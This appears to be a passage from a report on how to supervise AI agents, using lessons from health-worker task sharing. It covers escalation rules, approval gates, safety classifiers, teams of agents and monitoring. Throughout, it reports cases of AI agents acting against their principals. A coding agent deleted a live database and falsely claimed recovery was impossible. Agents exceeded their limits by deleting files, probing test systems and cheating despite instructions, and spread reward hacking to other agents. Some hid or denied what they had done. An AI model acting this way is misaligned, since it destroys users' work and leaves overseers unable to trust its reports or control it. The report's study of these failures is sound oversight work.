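Suppose *d* is 1 again, so the threshold is 1%. If the agent estimates its risk at 0.5% when the true figure is 3%, it goes ahead and incurs an expected loss of £15 that a £5 question would have prevented. If it estimates 3% when the true figure is 0.5%, it spends £5 on a question to prevent an expected loss of £2.50. An unnecessary question wastes at most £5, but failing to ask a necessary one can cost almost £500.

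An agent can estimate its average risk of error correctly and still misjudge when to ask. For example, an agent might place 1,000 brochure orders. It understands 990 of the requests and has a 0.1% chance of getting each of those orders wrong. It has misread the other 10, and each of those orders has a 50% chance of being wrong. Because it can't tell which requests it has misread, it assigns every order the correct average risk of 0.6%. At that risk, about six orders would go wrong at a cost of £3,000, while asking about all 1,000 would cost £5,000, so it asks about none. The 10 misread requests account for £2,500 of the £3,000.

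The company could compare the agent's estimates with its actual errors, but measuring a small risk takes many cases. By the same calculation as for Nolla's prescriptions, the company would have to check about 300 orders and find no errors before the 95% upper bound on the error rate fell to 1%. Even then, it could not tell from the overall rate which orders the agent had misread.

### Approval gates

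An approval gate makes the agent wait for a person before taking any action on a fixed list, however confident the agent is. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, call this pause a checkpoint and contrast it with escalation that the agent starts itself. They recommend checkpoints for steps known in advance to need review, and escalation where the agent's reliability varies in ways nobody can specify beforehand. The suicide question in the Friendship Bench questionnaire works like a checkpoint, because a "yes" leads to a referral whatever the counsellor thinks.

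If most of the misread brochure requests come from new clients, the company could require approval for every new client's order. Suppose this covers 40 orders, including eight of the 10 misread ones. The approvals cost £200 and prevent about £2,000 of expected losses if the employee catches every error, but only about £270 if the employee catches 13.6% of them. Under this rule, the agent doesn't have to estimate its own risk of error, but the outcome still depends on the person who approves. The rule also doesn't cover the two misread orders from existing clients.

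Irreversible actions are obvious candidates for the list of actions that need approval, even though hernia surgeons in Sierra Leone did not need approval for each operation. Such actions also appear to be rare among AI agents. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, Anthropic classified only 0.8% as irreversible. Requiring approval for those alone would stop an agent about once every 125 actions, leaving the person more attention for each request. But Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions, and the model had access to only part of each customer's system.

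Software should enforce the list. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) describe a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. An agent without permission to delete the database could not have done so, however it interpreted its instructions.

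Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team subscriptions have started by default in a mode where a second AI system, a classifier, checks actions in place of most approval requests. The classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's systems. It should never approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets elsewhere. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

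In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, so requiring both the classifier and a tester to approve each command would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%. This is strong evidence that routine approval by tired users adds little, but Anthropic was testing its own product and does not report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

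### Several agents sharing one person

When one person supervises several agents, a question from one agent can also delay the others' questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack one fact, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, an agent can search old records for the fact, do work that does not depend on it, or send a question to the person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question per period.

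For an agent with no other work to do, the best policy has two thresholds, both measured in failed searches. The first determines when the agent should ask a question, and the second determines when it should stop searching if it is still waiting for an answer.

In one example, there is a 60% chance that the records contain the fact, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search therefore has a 30% chance of success. Each failure makes it less likely that the fact is there, so the chance of success falls to 21% on the second search, 14% on the third, and 8%, 4% and 2% on the next three. Each search carries a penalty of 0.1 units. While a question is waiting, a successful search saves 3 units, 1 for the person's time and 2 for the expected delay. Searching is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 0.1 ÷ 3, or 3.3%, so the agent should stop after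 five failures.

When the agent should ask depends on the loss caused by the interruption itself. In the same example, it should ask at once if that loss is at most 1.5 units, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three if it is 8. If the loss is 60, the agent should search six times before asking, which is longer than it would keep searching with a question already waiting.

An agent that has other work to do may need to ask sooner, because it can work while it waits. In another example, when the agent has one unit of other work, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%, yet asking early is still the better policy. A company that judges its agents by how rarely they ask may therefore be rewarding the wrong behaviour.

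The order in which the person answers questions also matters. Suppose one agent is making an urgent purchase that depends on a fact that is probably in the records, and another is making a less urgent purchase that depends on a fact that probably isn't. If these are the only two questions, the person should answer the urgent one first. If a third agent needs a fact that only the person knows, it can be better to answer the less urgent question first. The agent making the urgent purchase will probably find its answer in the records in the meantime, which leaves the person free to answer the third agent.

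Wang and colleagues developed a scheduling method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the method's average penalty was 0.07% above the lowest possible and 18–31% below those of three simple rules. Asking the person about everything led to a penalty 60% higher than the best policy's when the person was available a quarter of the time, but 6% higher when the person was always available.

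They also tried the method with language-model agents that chose suppliers. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, it saved 11% compared with a version that ignored the queue. But that result comes from only 10 sets of tasks and varied widely between them.

The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, and that an agent knows which fact it lacks and never guesses. It can therefore help a company schedule questions, but can't help when an agent has misread a request and sees nothing to ask about.

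### Taking over and handing back

Yan and colleagues consider when a person should take over from an agent entirely. They start from the idea that an agent's errors cluster, because a mistake can become part of the information the agent uses next. In one recorded session, an agent tried to open a file in the wrong place, although an earlier search had found the file's location. It later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already seen the code for that step.

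They describe this pattern with a Hawkes process, in which each error temporarily raises the rate of further errors. In an invented example, an agent normally makes 0.1 errors an hour. Each error adds 0.4 to the hourly rate, and this addition halves every hour. Just after a first error, the rate is 0.5. If a second error follows an hour later, the rate reaches 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. A company might have a person take over when the rate passes 0.6 and hand control back when it falls to 0.2, about two hours and 35 minutes later. The gap between the two limits keeps control from passing back and forth after every small change.

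Some evidence suggests that errors cluster. In records of coding sessions from five software projects, and in 950 runs of a test that gave agents conflicting goals, models that included past errors predicted later ones better than models that did not. But the coding sessions used to check the predictions contained only 52 errors, and Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. A difficult stretch of work could also cause several errors without one leading to another.

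Their results on taking over come entirely from simulation. When the agent started in charge, the best policy they found gave the person control 46% of the time. This fell to 1% when they halved the strength of the clustering and rose to 74% when they increased it by half. When they raised the cost of the person's time from 25% below the standard level to 25% above it, the person's share of control fell from 76% to 14%. Higher charges for each handover made whoever started in control more likely to stay there.

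These percentages depend on three assumptions that a company would have to check: the supervisor learns of errors promptly, checking reliably reduces their spread, and risk falls as time passes without an error. In practice, waiting does not remove a false statement from an agent's notes, so the person should find and correct the original mistake before handing control back to the agent. The model also leaves out emergency stops, which need a separate rule that takes effect immediately.

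### Writing the boundary down

Many organisations scatter these decisions across an agent's instructions and software settings. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that people should set the rules and the conditions for escalation before the agent starts. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. If she approved every reply, she would save no time, and if she looked only at overall patterns, she would notice some harm too late. She can instead write rules in advance, check what the agent did and then revise the rules.

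Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose a written policy that sorts actions into three tiers. They illustrate it with a group of agents that prepare hospital patients for discharge:

| Part of the policy | Rule for the discharge agents |
|---|---|
| May do alone | Read the patient's chart, compare medication lists and look up appointments |
| May propose to a clinician | Flag differences between medication lists and draft discharge instructions |
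| May never do | Sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient or change standing medication orders |
| Must stop | Chart data still missing after two hours, a system failure or a clinician's override |
| Must escalate | A conflict between agents that remains after a set number of attempts |
| After a change of model | Repeat the tests of every tier and escalation rule, and get clinical approval |

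Suppose a patient's chart lists 5 mg of a drug and the pharmacy's record lists 10 mg. The medication agent flags the difference, and the coordinating agent includes it in a draft for the clinician. Neither agent is allowed to correct the dose. If the agents can't resolve the conflict within a time limit, the case goes to the clinician on call. The policy does not specify what happens if that clinician never opens the case. Referrals can often fail after the first step, as they did for the children with severe malaria.

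Most of these rules are easier to apply than the "predetermined safety thresholds" in Doctronic's agreement. Software can check whether data have been missing for two hours, and it can withhold permission to sign an order. The medication rule, however, depends on the agent noticing the difference.

Arora and colleagues also propose that a team justify using an agent before building one. Their target for the discharge agents is to cut delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patients. Setting a target in advance is sensible, but 90 patients are too few to show whether errors have fallen by that much. If 20% of discharges currently involve a medication error, success would mean about 14 errors instead of 18, a difference that chance could easily produce. The proposal draws on advice from two experienced practitioners, and no hospital has yet tested it.

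### Who is responsible in a team of agents

A company can also have agents supervise each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of agents are as careful as a single agent running on the same model. In the main experiment, the agents wrote a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a manager that divided up the work and eight coders that each wrote one part.

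The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14, at $4,000 per treatment and $500 per discharge. The agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

On Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points on two other models and no more than five on the remaining two. In a second experiment, agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Testing a single agent therefore does not reliably predict how a team will behave, even on the same model.

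Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and find that it missed sick patients. Those that did find this were less likely to try to fix it. Some treated the problem as another agent's job or found reasons to accept it.

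The researchers compared several arrangements with the ordinary team. They also calculated how much of each arrangement's gain disappeared after they accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share of the gain explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
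| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| One coder as safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Written safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it, including parts written by other agents. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. The document hardly affected how often agents tested the program, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious instead. Teams reliably matched a single agent only when they had both the lead and the document.

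Review by dedicated reviewers, fellow coders or the manager did not close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole program did not close it either. Requiring coders to escalate safety concerns to the manager also failed to close it, perhaps because a coder that never tests the whole program has no concerns to escalate.

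The evidence is weaker outside the sepsis task. The safety lead and document also worked best for the news recommender, but the three behaviours consistently explained part of that gap on only one model. In a third experiment, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical projects. On an older model, teams with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical proposals than a single agent did, but several newer models showed little gap between teams and single agents to begin with. All the models came from Anthropic, and another AI model judged the agents' behaviour from their transcripts.

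The single agent is also a debatable standard for judging the team, because catching more sepsis cases meant spending more, and a team that missed cases was partly following its other instruction. A hospital that used such a team would have to decide which goal comes first, then give one agent the duty and the authority to check the finished program against that goal. The Leng review similarly recommended that one named doctor be responsible for each physician associate.

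## Differences between health workers and AI agents that limit the comparison

Several differences limit how far evidence about health workers applies to AI agents. One is that the eight coders in the sepsis experiment all ran on the same model, whereas eight nurses would be different people. Some differences require tighter boundaries than a health service would set, while others allow checks that no clinic could afford.

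### Shared mistakes

An error in one AI agent can affect every clinic that uses a copy of it. Suppose 1,000 clinics each employ one nurse, and each nurse has a 1% chance of having learned a child's dose wrongly. About 10 clinics will give the wrong dose. If the clinics instead use copies of one AI agent with the same 1% chance of error, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 will give the wrong dose and a 99% chance that none will. The average is 10 clinics either way, but a health service can cope with 10 failing clinics far more easily than with 1,000.

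The shared mistake is also harder to notice. Ten clinics with unusually ill children stand out from the rest, but if all 1,000 make the same error, comparing them won't reveal it. A copy of the agent is also a poor reviewer, because it tends to miss the same things. If an agent misses 5% of the contradictions in insurance claims and a second reviewer independently misses 5%, only 0.25% get past both. If the second reviewer is a copy that misses 80% of what the first missed, 4% get past both. Supervision should therefore include a person, a different model or a fixed software check. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on AI agents, lists correlated failure among the drawbacks of using several agents together.

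Health workers who took the same course can also share a misunderstanding, so this is a difference of degree. Copies of a model do not always act alike, and they can influence each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could report the fault, and their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. On one OpenAI model, 7% of agents working alone broke this rule. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

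Cheating spread even when a reviewer rejected it. In one experiment an AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. Warnings worked better. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning about the faulty test, and two after a second. A supervisor who finds bad work should therefore tell the other agents what is wrong with it, as well as rejecting it. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and tested only programming problems, so the results do not show how often cheating spreads in ordinary work. The model also matters a lot, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

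### Uneven competence

A nurse who takes a careful history and knows a drug's side effects can probably also tell when a patient looks too ill for the clinic, because the same training covered all these skills. Holmström (2026) argues in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* that an AI agent's success at one step is weak evidence about the next. Holmström starts from a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which management consultants using GPT-4 worked faster and better on some tasks but gave fewer correct answers on another that looked similar.

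Models newer than GPT-4 are uneven too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Many benchmarks favour tasks with easily verified answers, a limitation also noted in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. A high overall benchmark score is therefore a poor basis for deciding what an agent may do alone.

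Holmström gives the example of an agent that handles billing enquiries. From one screen, it might look up an invoice, draft and send a reply, change the customer's account or waive a fee. Suppose it handles nine kinds of enquiry correctly 99% of the time but gets only 60% of hardship claims right. If all ten kinds are equally common, its average is about 95%, which would look good enough to approve. The company should set the agent's scope separately for each kind of enquiry, much as the consultants in Sierra Leone authorised surgeons for one kind of hernia repair. It should also base escalation on facts that software can detect, such as a payment that matches no invoice, because the agent may not detect when it has moved from a task it does well to one it does badly.

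### Misreporting

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, giving the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines these figures with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

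| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences between models could be due to chance, but chance can't explain the full range of 0.8% to 62.8%. The scenarios test for cheating, so the rates in everyday work may be quite different.

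AI agents that cheat sometimes also give a false report of their work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable's write-up mentioned the extra runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The researchers had to check every result themselves, which used up much of the time the agents were meant to save.

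Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for checking. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Health workers sometimes misreport their work too, so supervisors in Mali phoned households to confirm visits. Supervisors can similarly check an agent's results directly, for example by opening the files it reported changing. Zhu and Cai call an agent's work verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own account can confirm it.

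An agent also may not respect a written limit on its scope. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 security puzzles under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still cheated, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test system. Four models cheated more under a stricter instruction, though this could be chance, since each model made only 23 attempts under each set. A company that wants to keep an agent off the web should block its internet access as well as instruct it not to browse.

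### New versions

A nurse is still largely the same nurse after a training course, but a new version of a model can behave very differently from the last one. In the Gray Swan tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as the earlier Claude Opus 5, but a company that moved from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 4 Hydrogen might see more than twice as much cheating.

Changes other than replacing the model also matter. Zhu and Cai argue that any test result is specific to a particular combination of model, surrounding software, working environment and the person or organisation delegating the work. The same model can do better or worse when it has different commands available. Holmström proposes that a company reapprove an agent after a change to its model, instructions, policies or connected systems, or if staff begin to override it more or less often. A reasonable approach is to supervise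 the changed agent more closely until it has a record of its own, as an employer might with a new employee who has good references.

### Supervisors who are less able than the agent

In task sharing, health workers refer hard cases to someone with more skill, but for some tasks the AI may now be more skilled. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that gathers information about a simulated patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. In more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

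The physicians worked alone, without the specialists who would often see such cases, and the simulation did not measure treatment or patients' health. The results are strong evidence that the system diagnoses simulated cases better than a physician working alone, but weak evidence about how it would perform in a hospital. Microsoft plans to study its performance in a hospital in Boston.

A physician who reviews such a system's answers can easily make them worse. The system would get about 83 of every 100 complex cases right. If the physician corrected eight of the 17 wrong answers but made nine of the right ones wrong, there would be fewer correct answers after the review than before it. Something similar happened with AMIE, where reviewers' edits made diagnoses worse more often than they improved them.

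A supervisor who is less able than the agent can still be useful. Checking a diagnosis is often easier than making it. For example, a biopsy can confirm a rare cancer that the physician would never have considered. The physician can also examine the patient for signs the agent cannot detect, and ask whether the patient wants the treatment. Hospital managers supervise surgeons whose operations they could not perform, largely by tracking deaths and complications. When the agent is better at the task, supervisors should spend less time second-guessing its answers and more time checking the information it started from and what happened afterwards.

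Escalation rules also have to change, because sending difficult cases to a person helps only if that person is better at them than the system. If MAI-DxO is unsure about a rare disease, another test or a specialist would probably help more than a lone generalist. A refusal of treatment should go to a person however confident the system is, because someone with the authority to act on it needs to discuss it. In Epoch's tests, however, no model met the standard for employees, so an organisation has to establish whether the person or the system is better at each task.

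### When the alternative is no care

Much task sharing began because patients would otherwise have gone without treatment, as many HIV patients in the Free State did. Dominic King, a vice-president for health at Microsoft AI, made a related argument when he told TechCrunch that the biggest problem in care is the growing gap between demand for medical expertise and its supply. The shortage is real, but we cannot infer from it what a particular patient would have done without AI.

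Suppose an AI service treats 80% of its patients correctly, and a doctor would treat 90% correctly. Of every 100 people who use the service, 20 had no access to a doctor and 80 would otherwise have seen one. The service adds 16 correct treatments in the first group and loses eight in the second. This is a net gain of eight, although most users are getting worse care than a doctor would have given them. The operator should ask users what they would have done without the service and report results for the two groups separately.

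The no-care argument can justify a wider scope where nobody else is available. But escalation is also most likely to fail in those places, as it did for many children with severe malaria. Even a correct diagnosis does little good if the clinic has no drugs. The argument is weak where people already do the work well, as the doctors at the private clinics in the MANAS trial probably did.

In an office, the alternative to an AI agent is usually an employee or a delay. A town council might reasonably let an agent sort a backlog of letters that nobody would otherwise open for months. Once staff have caught up, the council should compare the agent's work with theirs before letting it continue.

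### Accountability

Health workers who harm patients can lose their job or licence, so they have a reason to be careful. An AI agent has neither to lose, so someone else must be able to stop it and compensate the people it harms. Holmström argues that people remain accountable even when an agent completes routine cases without approval, but warns that they tend to become less involved in the work, which makes it harder to intervene.

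Putting a doctor's name on every decision an agent makes does not settle who should answer for its errors. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a month, spending two minutes on each would take a doctor 333 hours. It would be fair to discipline the doctor for skipping the sample review or ignoring a warning, but not for missing an error they had no time to look for. The company that chose the agent's scope and the amount of review should answer for that error. Nolla's agreement with Utah goes some way towards this by banning liability disclaimers.

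Suspending an AI model is also more disruptive than suspending a nurse, because every clinic that uses the model needs a replacement on the same day, rather than just one clinic. Officials may therefore hesitate to suspend a model. An organisation should work out how staff would cope without the agent before widening the agent's scope.

The people an agent affects often did not choose it and do not operate it. Zhu and Cai argue that these people need their own ways to learn of a decision, contest it and obtain a remedy. For example, if an agent wrongly closes a tenant's repair request, the tenant needs to be able to reach someone who can reopen it.

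### Logs, full review and staged tests

An agent's log can record every question it asked, every file it opened and every command it ran, which is much more than the health workers in Ethiopia wrote down. A reviewer can see whether the agent asked about weight loss, but if it didn't, the log can't show what the patient would have answered.

Logs are useful even when agents are deceptive. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by an organisation that tests AI models, includes 25 incidents in which an agent overstepped its limits and deceived someone. In five incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But none of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of these incidents. The collection may be misleading on this point, because an agent that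 erased the evidence would be less likely to appear in it.

Software can also read every log, which no clinical supervisor could do. If five of 1,000 decisions are seriously wrong, a person who reviews a random 5% of the decisions and catches 90% of the errors among them will find 0.2 errors on average. An AI monitor that reads all 1,000 and catches 70% of the errors will find 3.5 on average. If the monitor also wrongly flags 2% of the sound decisions, staff will have about 23 cases to read, compared with 50 in the random sample.

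AISI used a monitor like this in its cheating tests and checked it against cheating that people had found. AISI treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect. Staff should therefore keep reviewing a small random sample to find out what the monitor misses.

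A developer can correct a known fault in every copy of an agent at once, whereas the Free State had to train its nurses over several sessions at each clinic. A bad correction spreads just as fast, so it is safer to release a change to a few copies first. Adding an instruction may also correct a fault only partly, as the security puzzles showed.

Before deploying an agent, an organisation can test it on thousands of staged cases, including rare emergencies. The hernia surgeons qualified after two assessed operations, but a clinic could test a patient-interviewing AI agent on 500 conversations in which someone hints at suicide. The tests should reproduce the agent's working conditions, including any other agents whose work it will see. But testing may become less informative as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)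 report that the abilities models need for AI research are getting harder to measure.
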